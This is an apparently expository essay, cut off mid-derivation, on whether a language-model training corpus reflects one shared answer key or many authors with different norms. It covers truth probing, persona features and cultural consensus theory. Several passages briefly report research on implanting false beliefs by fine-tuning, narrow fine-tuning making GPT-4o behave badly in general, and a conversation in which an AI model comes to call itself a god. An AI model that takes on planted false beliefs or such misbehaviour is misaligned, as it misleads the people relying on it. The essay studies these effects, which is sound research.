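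Authors who disagree about many facts can still share a norm that their text reveals. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) describe a corpus as a mixture over belief states, from a legendary Viking hero's to an online coffee-maker reviewer's. In the simplest version of their argument, authors pick at random from the sentences they believe. Merrill et al. prove that, in this case, one sentence implies another exactly when an author who has just written the first is as likely to write the second next as to repeat the first.

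Suppose some authors think John has one cat and others think he has three. Anyone who writes "John has at least two cats" also believes that he has at least one, and is equally likely to write either sentence next. But some authors who write "John has at least one cat" would never go on to write that he has at least two. This asymmetry shows which sentence implies the other, even though the authors disagree about how many cats John has.

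These authors use words with the same meanings, and the proof assumes that they write what they believe. Merrill and colleagues also prove a version for authors who try to be informative and brief. The method is far from practical. The researchers estimate that testing ten-word sentences by counting would take about ten million times the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### Orderly heterogeneity

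Linguists argued over a similar question in the 1960s. In *Empirical Foundations for a Theory of Language Change*, Weinreich, Labov and Herzog (1968) argued that Chomsky treated language as a homogeneous object, and called this "needlessly unrealistic". They traced the difficulty to Hermann Paul, who concluded in 1880 that there are as many languages as individuals and that a group's language is a kind of average of them. An average makes sense for vowels, since one can fall between two others, but as Weinreich and colleagues point out, it has no obvious meaning when some people call a fizzy drink "soda" and others call it "pop".

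Their alternative was "orderly heterogeneity". Speakers differ, but in patterns that depend on factors such as age, class and the formality of the occasion, and part of knowing a language is knowing how to handle these differences. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of William Labov (2025), speakers might use a form at different rates while the same linguistic and social factors constrained them all. Labov treated whether a group of people made up one speech community as an empirical question, whereas Chomsky had assumed the answer.

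Orderly heterogeneity is the older counterpart of the author-mixture model, but it doesn't always imply different norms. New Yorkers varied by social class in how often they pronounced the r in words such as "car". When researchers played them recordings that differed only in this respect, all the subjects under forty unconsciously rated the r favourably, while those over forty varied. Weinreich and colleagues report that this agreement in judgment emerged as the classes grew further apart in how they actually spoke. The shared norm concerned prestige rather than morality, but the case suggests that people who write differently may still have the same ideas of what is right.

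### Any mixture is also a single process

Even when authors differ greatly, a corpus can be described as the output of one process. A process that first picks an author type with probability π(a) and then writes as an author of that type would produces every text with exactly the probability that the mixture formula gives. For example, the promise answers could come from a single machine that tosses a 60/40 coin and then answers as a holder or a rejecter.

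A theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti leads from a single process back to a mixture. It concerns exchangeable sequences, in which changing the order of the observations doesn't change their probability. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, write the result as

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(θ) Π p(xᵢ | θ) dθ.

An exchangeable sequence that could continue for ever behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity θ and then drawn each observation independently, given θ. Sentences are not exchangeable, because word order matters. Zhang and colleagues treat exchangeability as a reasonable approximation only for some features of a text, such as its topics.

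The theorem does apply to an author who answers an endless series of questions like those about Anna and Ben, if the order makes no difference. θ is the author's chance of saying "yes". On the 60/40 explanation, θ is 0.95 for holders and 0.05 for rejecters. On the single-reasoner explanation, θ is 0.59 for everyone, so the mixture has only one component.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't specify what θ stands for. *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) describes the distribution of θ both as uncertainty about a hidden variable and as heterogeneity in a population. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) calls θ fictitious, since nobody observes it, but notes that an infinite sequence of observations determines its value. Enough answers from one author would therefore show that the author says "yes" 5% of the time,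 but not whether the other 95% of answers express a conviction or a mistake.

Economists face the same ambiguity in random utility models, where each option has a fixed value plus a random part and a person picks the option with the highest total. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, explain that the randomness may come from a person's lack of information or from differences in taste across a population. If the random parts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the noisy reasoner's formula, with β equal to 1 divided by the distribution's scale. So the formula that described careless authors with one standard also describes people with different tastes who always choose their own favourite.

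A single agent can also represent a whole population. Feng and colleagues recount a proof that, under mild conditions, any random utility model has an equivalent "representative agent", who divides the choices among the options and gets a bonus for variety. With four or more options, however, some representative agents behave in ways that no random utility model reproduces. Since a single agent can reproduce the choices of many different populations, finding one that fits is poor evidence that the people share a standard.

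It can be hard to tell even whether people have consistent tastes from the totals of their choices. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, imagine diners who choose among chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half prefer chicken, half prefer steak, and nobody wants frogs' legs. A second group produces the same totals without having any consistent preferences. Half of them choose chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu, and the other half do the reverse. But if the consistent diners split 51 to 49 in favour of chicken, at least 2% of any group with the same totals must consistently prefer chicken.

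Defenders of the two models of a corpus can therefore describe the same process, with the same hidden variables and probabilities, but disagree about which variables count as error. A corpus of American English contains "soda", "pop" and "sdoa", and a process that produces all three needs one variable for the writer's region and another for typing mistakes. "Sdoa" is a misspelling of "soda", but "pop" is another region's word for the same drink. Frequency doesn't settle which differences are errors, because a common misspelling can appear more often than a rare regional word. The single-reasoner model treats rejection of the promise principle as an error, like "sdoa", while the author-mixture model treats it as a difference between authors, like "pop".

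## What a trained network represents under each model

A network has to predict "soda", "pop" and "sdoa" alike, whichever of them count as errors. Pre-training scores its predictions by log loss, which is the average over all the tokens in the corpus of

−log₂ q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where q is the probability the network gave to the token the author actually wrote. A token with a predicted probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a predicted probability of 1/8 costs three.

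Suppose a network puts probability q on "yes" for Anna's loan. Since 59% of authors write "yes", its expected loss is −0.59 log₂ q − 0.41 log₂(1 − q). This is lowest, at 0.98 bits, when q = 0.59. A network that put 90% on "yes" would have an expected loss of 1.45 bits, even if "yes" is correct and an ideal reasoner would be that sure of it.

For any context, the expected loss is the entropy of the corpus's distribution p, which no network can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's distribution q from p, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best possible network therefore reproduces p exactly, whether p came from one noisy reasoner or from many people who disagree.

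Log loss also depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, not on how it computes them. One network could store the fact that "yes" is correct along with an error rate of 41%. Another could store the shares of holders and rejecters, and a third just the number 0.59. All three would score the same on Anna's question. So the objective alone doesn't make a network store an ideal reasoner, even if the corpus is the damaged output of one. Real networks have limited size and never quite reach the minimum loss, and some ways of computing p are easier to learn than others, so finding out what they store requires experiments.

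### One answer as evidence about the author

The two explanations of the 59% make different predictions once the same author answers twice. Suppose a document contains an author's "yes" about Anna, and the network must predict what this author writes about Ben. On the single-reasoner explanation the slips are independent, so the probability of another "yes" is still 59%. On the 60/40 mixture, the first answer is evidence about the author's type. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the author holds the principle rises from 60% to

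(0.6 × 0.95) / 0.59 = 96.6%,

and the probability of a second "yes" becomes 0.966 × 0.95 + 0.034 × 0.05, or about 92%.

| The author's answer about Anna | "Yes" about Ben, single reasoner | "Yes" about Ben, 60/40 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 59% | 59% |
| "Yes" | 59% | 92% |
| "No" | 59% | 12% |

If the mixture model is right, a network that ignores the first answer has a loss of 0.98 bits on the second, while one that uses the first answer has a loss of 0.45 bits. Pre-training therefore rewards a network for estimating the author's type from earlier text, even though the types are unlabelled. If the single-reasoner model is right, estimating the type does not reduce the loss.

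An ideal predictor can still be badly wrong about an individual author. Of the authors who answer "yes" about Anna, 3.4% reject the principle and answered "yes" by mistake. Their chance of a second "yes" is 5%, but the predictor assigns them 92%, the same as everyone else who answered "yes".

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, works out a similar case exactly. A source produces a string of 0s and 1s in one of two hidden regimes. In one regime the symbols strictly alternate, and in the other each symbol is a fair coin toss. If π is the probability of the alternating regime given the string so far, the ideal predictor gives the alternating symbol a probability of

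π × 1 + (1 − π) × 1/2 = (1 + π)/2.

Suppose that the regime never changes and that both regimes were equally likely at the start. A fair coin alternates four times in a row with probability 1/16, so after four alternations π is 16/17 and the predictor gives a fifth alternation a probability of 97%. If the source is really the coin, the correct probability is 50%. More training wouldn't help, because the predictor already uses the text correctly but lacks information about the regime. Corielli shows that an outside signal pointing to the coin, and correct with probability γ, makes the coin the likelier regime only if γ is greater than π. Here the signal would have to be right more than 94% of the time.

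In Corielli's version, the regime can switch partway through the string, so it resembles an author's changing circumstances more than a fixed type. In both versions, the predictor's confidence depends partly on how common each kind of source is, and a common source can make the predictor overconfident about a rare one.

### Possible internal designs

Under the single-reasoner model, a good predictor could store one set of answers and a description of how authors get them wrong. Clues about the author, such as poor spelling, would change its predicted error rate but not the answer it represents as correct. Under the author-mixture model, these clues should also affect which answer the network produces.

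Andreas concludes that if a corpus was written by people with incompatible beliefs, we should not expect a network trained on it to have its own belief about any proposition. In his view, the network contains only the beliefs of the individual authors it models in a given context. Whether he is right depends on how the network models them, and there are several possibilities, all speculative.

In the crudest version of the many-authors model, the network is a lookup table. It has a separate routine for each author or subculture and uses the opening of a document to choose one. For an unfamiliar author, it blends the most similar routines, and the result still resembles an ordinary person. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) could do little more than change which routine runs or adjust it slightly.

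A more compact design represents each author as a position in a continuous space of possible minds. The network estimates this position from the text, and the position determines what the author knows, believes and cares about. Fine-tuning moves the position. But if each region of the space switches on some abilities and suppresses others, no position combines the knowledge of a chemist, a tax lawyer and a medieval historian. Fine-tuning would then struggle to produce a writer much more capable than those in the corpus.

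In a third design, the network uses one model of the world for all authors and reasons separately about what each author would know, believe and say. It could continue a text whose author is a kind of person missing from the corpus, such as a Quaker who collects tanks, by working out what those traits imply together. Fine-tuning might make the network write as an author who knows everything in the world model and reasons very well. The resulting system could outperform everyone who wrote the training text.

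This third network would contain something close to a single idealised reasoner, even though it learned from many authors who disagree. Andreas's conclusion would be too strong for it, at least on matters of fact. But on the promise principle, the shared world model might contain only the fact that 60% of authors hold it and 40% reject it. Making the imagined author better informed would settle the question only if the heterogeneity is weak.

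Some indirect evidence supports a shared model of basic facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes work by Slocum and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to implant false facts in language models. Many implanted facts behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle. This would be a little surprising if the network were a lookup table, because a false belief could be stored in one author's routine without conflicting with any other author's.

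### Probing for truth

Researchers usually find out what a network represents by training a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. If a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, researchers say the network has a "truth direction".

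Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It removes the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No", then trains a probe to assign each text a probability of being true. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the two probabilities, it minimises the average of

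[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min{p⁺, p⁻}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second rules out the easy solution of putting 50% on everything.

Burns and colleagues tested this on six language models and ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not already been trained on most of the questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. A probe trained only on whether Amazon reviews were positive averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, so it had learned more than the wording of one dataset.

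Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were not much affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like knowledge that survives when a model imitates an ignorant author, though they acknowledge that the unusual format may have caused the drop, since starting with *correctly* answered questions affected the models in a similar way.

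These results fit the single-reasoner model, since a network with one stored set of answers should have one truth direction, but they do not establish it. The method selects for consistency, and many things besides truth are consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any way of sorting questions into two groups achieves the lowest possible loss. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other, makes both terms of the loss zero.

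In the promise example, a probe that matches the holders' views assigns 1 to "yes" for both Anna and Ben, a probe that matches the rejecters' views assigns 0, and both have zero loss. The method doesn't distinguish a set of answers from its exact opposite, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. The noisy-reasoner formula had the same ambiguity.

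The proof shows that such probes are possible but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review, the probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to distinguish the two words. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a follow-up from 2024, states that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", it relies on knowledge being the next most prominent feature.

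In another experiment, more relevant to authors, Farquhar and colleagues added a character called Alice and her opinion of each review to the prompt, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which made this result more likely. They add that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

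A subtler version avoids that problem. Alice sorts short texts by topic, but because she dislikes capitalism, she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. The network saw examples of her answers, then a new text without one. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so both the right answer and Alice's answer could apparently be found in the network. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

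Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods, because features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a network predict internet text. Each set of beliefs would pass a consistency test about as well as the truth. Alizadeh and colleagues' search for consistent moral labels has a similar weakness where two coherent moral outlooks disagree.

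### Many authors, one world

Probes trained on labelled statements give stronger evidence of a truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Their simplest probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing two numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

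The probes detected more than how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives France a higher probability than any other country, although France makes the statement false. Across the negated statements about cities, truth and probability were correlated at −0.63. Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activations for false statements along the truth direction and measured how the model then labelled them. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the best direction in the middle-sized model scored 0.85. A direction trained only to separate likely text from unlikely text scored 0.70, so this test is less specific to truth than it first appears.

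These results fit either model of the corpus. Someone who holds the promise principle and someone who rejects it will both write that Tokyo is in Japan. A network that predicts them both needs to represent this fact only once, whether they are two noisy copies of one reasoner or two people with different values. A truth direction for geography is therefore evidence that authors describe the same world, which is true under both models. The two models would make different predictions only on contested questions, and Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial statements. They also point out that they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

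A network can learn to mark statements as true even though log loss does not measure truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) demonstrate one way this can happen. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, because the accuracy of the text so far helped to predict the rest. They found a similar pattern in larger pre-trained models.

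This mechanism requires accuracy to vary between documents. If all authors had the same error rate and made errors independently, the truth of one statement would not help predict the truth of the next, and tracking it would not improve the network's predictions. A truth direction that arises this way is therefore a sign that some authors are more accurate than others. The single-reasoner model can accommodate this weak heterogeneity by giving each author a separate β. A truth direction may also arise in other ways. For example, detecting a mistake in a forum thread can help a network predict that another person will correct it.

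### Probing for authors

Product reviews provide some of the clearest evidence that networks represent features of authors. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the trained network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Buyers of the same product can differ in taste, so an author feature changes the verdict here, as the author-mixture model predicts, though reviews also differ because some buyers received a faulty item.

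In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network groups accurate sources, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, into a truthful persona because they resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept. The network then infers from the context whether this persona is writing.

Their first test used Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Before Alpaca began its answer, a probe using only its activations for the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines a classifier's false alarms and misses into one figure.) They suggest that the probe was detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

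They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of answers that an automated judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers reduced it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. Since the training answers contained almost no information about the test questions, the fine-tuning seems to have changed which sort of author the model imitated.

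The evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Human judges found a rise from 32% to 58%. On a separate set of misconceptions, the rise was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the question.

The researchers also trained a small transformer on invented arithmetic so they could control what the authors in the training data believed. Each operator had two interpretations, and the researchers randomly chose one to call true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true interpretation and 1 under the false one. Every equation began with its author's name. In one version of the data, two authors used the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of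 the time. In the other version, each author was accurate about a different set of operators, so there was no group of generally truthful authors.

Probes for truthfulness did better on unfamiliar operators when the data contained a truthful group. In a related test, the training data had no examples of some authors using one of the operators. The network predicted that an author who was accurate elsewhere would also be accurate on that operator, but only when the data contained a truthful group. Otherwise, it predicted false answers even for the most accurate author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator.

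Joshi and colleagues also checked which answers the network had computed just before it produced one. For a truthful author, probes could recover the true answer 100% of the time and the false answer 79% of the time. For an untruthful author, they could recover the true answer 93% of the time and the false answer 96%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the author. This is more like shared knowledge with a separate model of the author than a lookup table, at least in a small network that is given the author's identity.

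But as with Andreas's encyclopedia, nothing in the data marks one group as right. If one group had accepted the promise principle and the other had rejected it, the network could have learned to compute both answers and select between them in the same way.

Larger models also seem to contain features for kinds of author. In work cited by Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that narrow fine-tuning had made behave badly in general. One internal feature largely controlled this behaviour, and it was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Lu and colleagues found a direction that tracks how far a model is acting as an AI assistant. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful people. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pre-training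 may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding a disproportionate number of them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on this work with the hypothesis that probes aimed at persona features will generalise better to new settings than ordinary probes.

A defender of the single-reasoner model could call such features a theory of bias, with one set of correct answers stored behind them, so a network imitating a mistaken character should still represent the truth. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tests something close to this. The paper uses directions that separated factual from non-factual answers in one of Google's Gemma models, and replays prewritten conversations to the model. In one, an AI model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling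 itself a god. The representations hardly changed for general questions, but for questions related to the conversation they flipped, so that factual answers now looked non-factual along those directions.

This is roughly what we would expect if a network tracks a character's beliefs, since people who believe in chakras still know the capital of France. It counts against a single fixed truth direction, but a network could still store the facts somewhere that these directions don't capture. Joshi and colleagues' small network, for example, computed the true answer even when it was about to write the false one.

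Researchers who want to say what a model "really" believes during role-play therefore need a baseline. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as whatever its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. It checks consistency by sampling five answers to each question, and discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. This definition is sensible for a finished assistant, but its standard is a single persona selected by post-training, and a base model has no ordinary persona.

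## How data can show one shared answer key or several

People who are all aiming at the same answers are in effect taking the same test. These answers make up the answer key, which may or may not be correct. A corpus's authors share one key according to the single-reasoner model, and have several according to the author-mixture model. Both claims are about people, so researchers can test them by questioning people, without looking inside a network.

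In the promise example, counting answers didn't help because each author supplied only one. Suppose instead that every author answers both the question about Anna and the one about Ben. On the single-reasoner explanation the slips are independent, so an author's two answers match with probability

0.59² + 0.41² = 0.348 + 0.168 = 0.516,

or about 52% of the time. On the 60/40 mixture, they match if the author expresses their own view both times or slips both times:

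0.95² + 0.05² = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.

| Answers compared | Match, single reasoner | Match, 60/40 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Two different authors on the same question | 52% | 52% |
| One author on both questions | 52% | 90.5% |

A small sample of authors is enough to distinguish the two explanations. If 18 of 20 authors give matching answers, that result is more than 900 times as probable under the mixture explanation as under the other.

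Differences in how careful authors are can't bring the single-reasoner model anywhere near the 90.5% match rate unless some authors are reliably wrong about both Anna and Ben. Suppose "yes" is correct, 18% of authors always know this, and the other 82% guess. The share of "yes" answers is still 59%, and an author's two answers now match 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 59% of the time. No other spread of ability that keeps this share gives a higher match rate, provided that every author is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Authors who are reliably wrong have their own answer key, and we can't tell from the test whether it came from a bad textbook or from a different view of promises.

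Someone who says "yes" to every question gives matching answers about Anna and Ben without having any view about promises. A better questionnaire would include some questions where the principle implies "no", such as whether Anna may keep the money for another month.

### Marking a test without the answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask members of a community about plants or diseases and get conflicting answers. They don't know the community's own answers or which informants know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a method for estimating both at once, now called cultural consensus theory.

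They assume that one key applies to everyone and that informants answer independently of one another. Each informant i also has a fixed competence Dᵢ, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any given question. An informant who doesn't know the answer guesses among the L options, so the probability of a correct answer is

Dᵢ + (1 − Dᵢ)/L.

For example, someone with a competence of 0.7 gets 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 76% of five-option questions right.

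Now take two informants, i and j. With probability DᵢDⱼ they both know the answer, so they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer one time in L. The probability that they agree is therefore

mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L,

and rearranging this gives

(L mᵢⱼ − 1)/(L − 1) = DᵢDⱼ.

The left side is the agreement between two people, corrected for chance. An anthropologist can calculate it by counting how often their answers match, and it equals the product of their competences.

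Agreement among three informants is enough to calculate each one's competence without knowing the answer key. Suppose the corrected agreement is 0.63 between Ruth and Sam, 0.45 between Ruth and Tariq, and 0.35 between Sam and Tariq. Then Ruth's competence squared is 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Sam's is 0.7 and Tariq's is 0.5.

The competences then help to recover the key, because better-informed people's answers deserve more weight. On a true/false question, someone with competence D is right with probability (1 + D)/2, so the odds that their answer is right are (1 + D) to (1 − D). These odds are 19 to 1 for Ruth and 3 to 1 for Tariq. If Ruth says "true" and two people as competent as Tariq say "false", "true" is still about twice as likely, because 19 is about twice 3 × 3. Romney and colleagues report good results from as few as four informants in familiar domains.

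### Why the signs matter

The corrected agreements between pairs of informants form a table. If there is one key, each entry is the product of the two informants' competences. Factor analysis is a standard test for this pattern. The method represents the table using sets of hidden scores, called factors, with one score per person in each set. A person's score on a factor is their loading, and the factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. One shared key should produce one dominant factor, on which each person's loading is their competence.

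The usual rule of thumb is that a group has a single answer key if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second and nobody has negative competence. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a different measure of fit, but the eigenvalue ratio remains common.

The promise example shows why the ratio needs the check on signs. Suppose the authors answer many yes/no questions that the principle settles. Two holders give the same answer 90.5% of the time, as do two rejecters, so either pair has a corrected agreement of 2 × 0.905 − 1 = 0.81. A holder and a rejecter give the same answer only 9.5% of the time, so their corrected agreement is −0.81.

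A single factor reproduces this table exactly. If every holder has a loading of 0.9 and every rejecter a loading of −0.9, the product is 0.81 for two members of the same camp and −0.81 for two members of opposite camps. The eigenvalues are the same as they would be if everyone were a careful holder, so the disagreement shows up only in the minus signs and not in the eigenvalue ratio. Competence is a probability and can't be negative, so Romney and colleagues state that their model doesn't apply to people whose answers are truly negatively correlated.

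Two camps can also pass both checks if their keys overlap enough. Suppose 60% of a large population have one key and 40% have another, the two keys agree on three-quarters of the yes/no questions, and everyone is equally careful. The corrected agreement between members of different camps is half as high as within a camp. All the loadings are positive, and the first eigenvalue is about 3.2 times the second, so the rule of thumb wrongly indicates a single key.

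A broad questionnaire could easily hide a disagreement about promises, because people who disagree about promises agree about most other things, including many moral questions. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a shared norm in a corpus. Testing the contested questions separately is safer.

### Allowing for several keys

Later versions of the theory drop the assumption of a single key. Anders and Batchelder published one in 2012, and Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, build on a related model for answers on a continuous scale. Each person belongs to one of several groups, and each group has its own key. Faced with question k, person i in group g forms the judgment

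Yᵢₖ = T₉ₖ + εᵢₖ,

where T₉ₖ is the value in the group's key and εᵢₖ is a random error. The typical size of the error is the difficulty of the question divided by the person's competence. Two further numbers for each person allow for habits in using rating scales, since some people favour the extremes and others lean towards one end.

The model can therefore distinguish a careless member of the majority, whose answers scatter around the majority's key, from a careful member of a minority, whose answers stay close to a different key. In the promise example, it would find two keys with opposite answers and place about 60% of the authors in one group.

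Gürkan and Suchow estimate the number of groups from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Older models treat each question as unrelated to the others, so they need many answers to each one. Gürkan and Suchow address this by using a pre-trained network's numerical descriptions of the things in the questions, such as foods or faces, to predict how a group would answer questions it hasn't been asked.

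In a second paper, *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) applied a model with several keys to a survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about AI in September 2021. They found four keys, shared by 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One group was consistently more positive than the others, and another was consistently more negative.

So about 58% of respondents held the majority view, but there was no consensus. This doesn't show that Americans had four sets of values, because some of the questions asked how likely AI was to bring particular benefits, and another asked how well regulated it was. People might well come to agree on the answers if they had the same information, in which case the heterogeneity would be weak.

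### Comparing countries with language models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare people with language models. Their human data came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, work and politics. They divided the questions into 12 domains and chose ten countries. Five, including Japan and Greece, have little ethnic diversity by a standard index, and Pothugunta and Lalor call them single-culture. They call the other five, which are more diverse and include Malaysia and the United States, multi-culture.

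They then asked ten language models to answer the same questions the way someone from each country would. Each model received six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. For each country and domain, they estimated one key from the people's answers and another from the models' answers. They measured how often the two keys matched, and whether a single factor explained more of the variation among the models than among the people.

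| Domain | Same answer, multi-culture | Same answer, single-culture | Extra variation explained in models, multi-culture | Extra variation explained in models, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.167 | +0.176 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.228 | +0.121 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.202 | +0.150 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | +0.139 | +0.082 |
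| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.031 | −0.305 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34% | 50% | −0.101 | −0.216 |

Pothugunta and Lalor describe three patterns. The first, which they call consensus inflation, appeared on religion and corruption, where the models usually reached the same answers as the people but agreed with one another more than the people did. The second, a heterogeneity gap, appeared on science and economics, where the models also agreed with one another more than the people did, but mostly on answers that differed from the people's. The third, a consensus gap, appeared on happiness in the single-culture countries, where the people had a fairly coherent shared view and the models did not. The results for ethical values, the domain closest to the promise example, look similar to those for happiness.

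The models' extra agreement does not establish that training on a corpus merges its authors into one. The researchers set the models' temperature to 0, so each model always gave its most probable answer. A model that had learned the 59/41 split on Anna's loan perfectly would answer "yes" every time, and a panel of such models would look unanimous. The theory also requires independent respondents, but six prompts to one model don't provide six of them, so some of the extra agreement may come from counting the same model more than once. The ten models also include assistants such as GPT-4o, whose answers depend on post-training as well as on the corpus.

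A further problem is that Pothugunta and Lalor's competence scores can't show whether any of the 120 combinations of country and domain contains opposed camps, because the scores use each loading's absolute value. The signs of all the loadings on a factor can be reversed together without changing anything, so a researcher has to choose which direction counts as positive. Using absolute values avoids this choice, but in the promise example, holders with a loading of 0.9 and rejecters with a loading of −0.9 would all get the same high competence score. The estimated key is an average of answers weighted by competence, so with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0 it would be 0.59, which rounds to "yes". The result would look like a strong consensus in favour of the principle. Flipping all the signs together, so that most people have positive loadings, would have kept the two camps distinguishable.

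### Simulated citizens who agree

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to personas played by a language model. They wanted to bring the model's answers to moral dilemmas closer to those of people in a given country. For each of 20 countries, they used World Values Survey data to write four persona prompts. Three described young, middle-aged and older people, and one described the population as a whole. One model then answered 310 dilemmas as each persona, choosing whom to spare in an unavoidable car crash.

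Dao-Sy and colleagues treated the four personas as informants and found a median eigenvalue ratio of 23.3 with Qwen2.5-7B and 22.2 with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The ratio was above 3 for every country with both models. The personas were unanimous on about nine dilemmas in ten, although in the most divided country they split on about a third.

The four simulated authors share one key, but that is poor evidence that a country's real inhabitants do. All four ran on the same network, so any preference the network has by default counts four times. The key may not be specific to the country either. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave their method another country's profile, the results were slightly worse on average, but the correct profile did better in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. They acknowledge that the four personas don't represent every member of a country.

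Simulation can also exaggerate disagreement. In a study by Kim and colleagues, giving a model a social or political identity changed its moral decisions substantially more than the same identity changes people's. So whether simulated authors appear to share an answer key may depend largely on which identities the researcher writes into the prompts.

### Contradicting oneself and contradicting others

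Another way to separate noise from settled differences is to ask people the same question twice. People should contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another if disagreement is all noise, and less often if they have different standards.

The relationship is exact for yes/no questions. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i says "yes" on any occasion, and let p̄ be the average across people. Two people picked at random disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One person contradicts themselves with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging this over everyone gives

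rate of disagreement with others − rate of disagreement with oneself = 2 Var(p),

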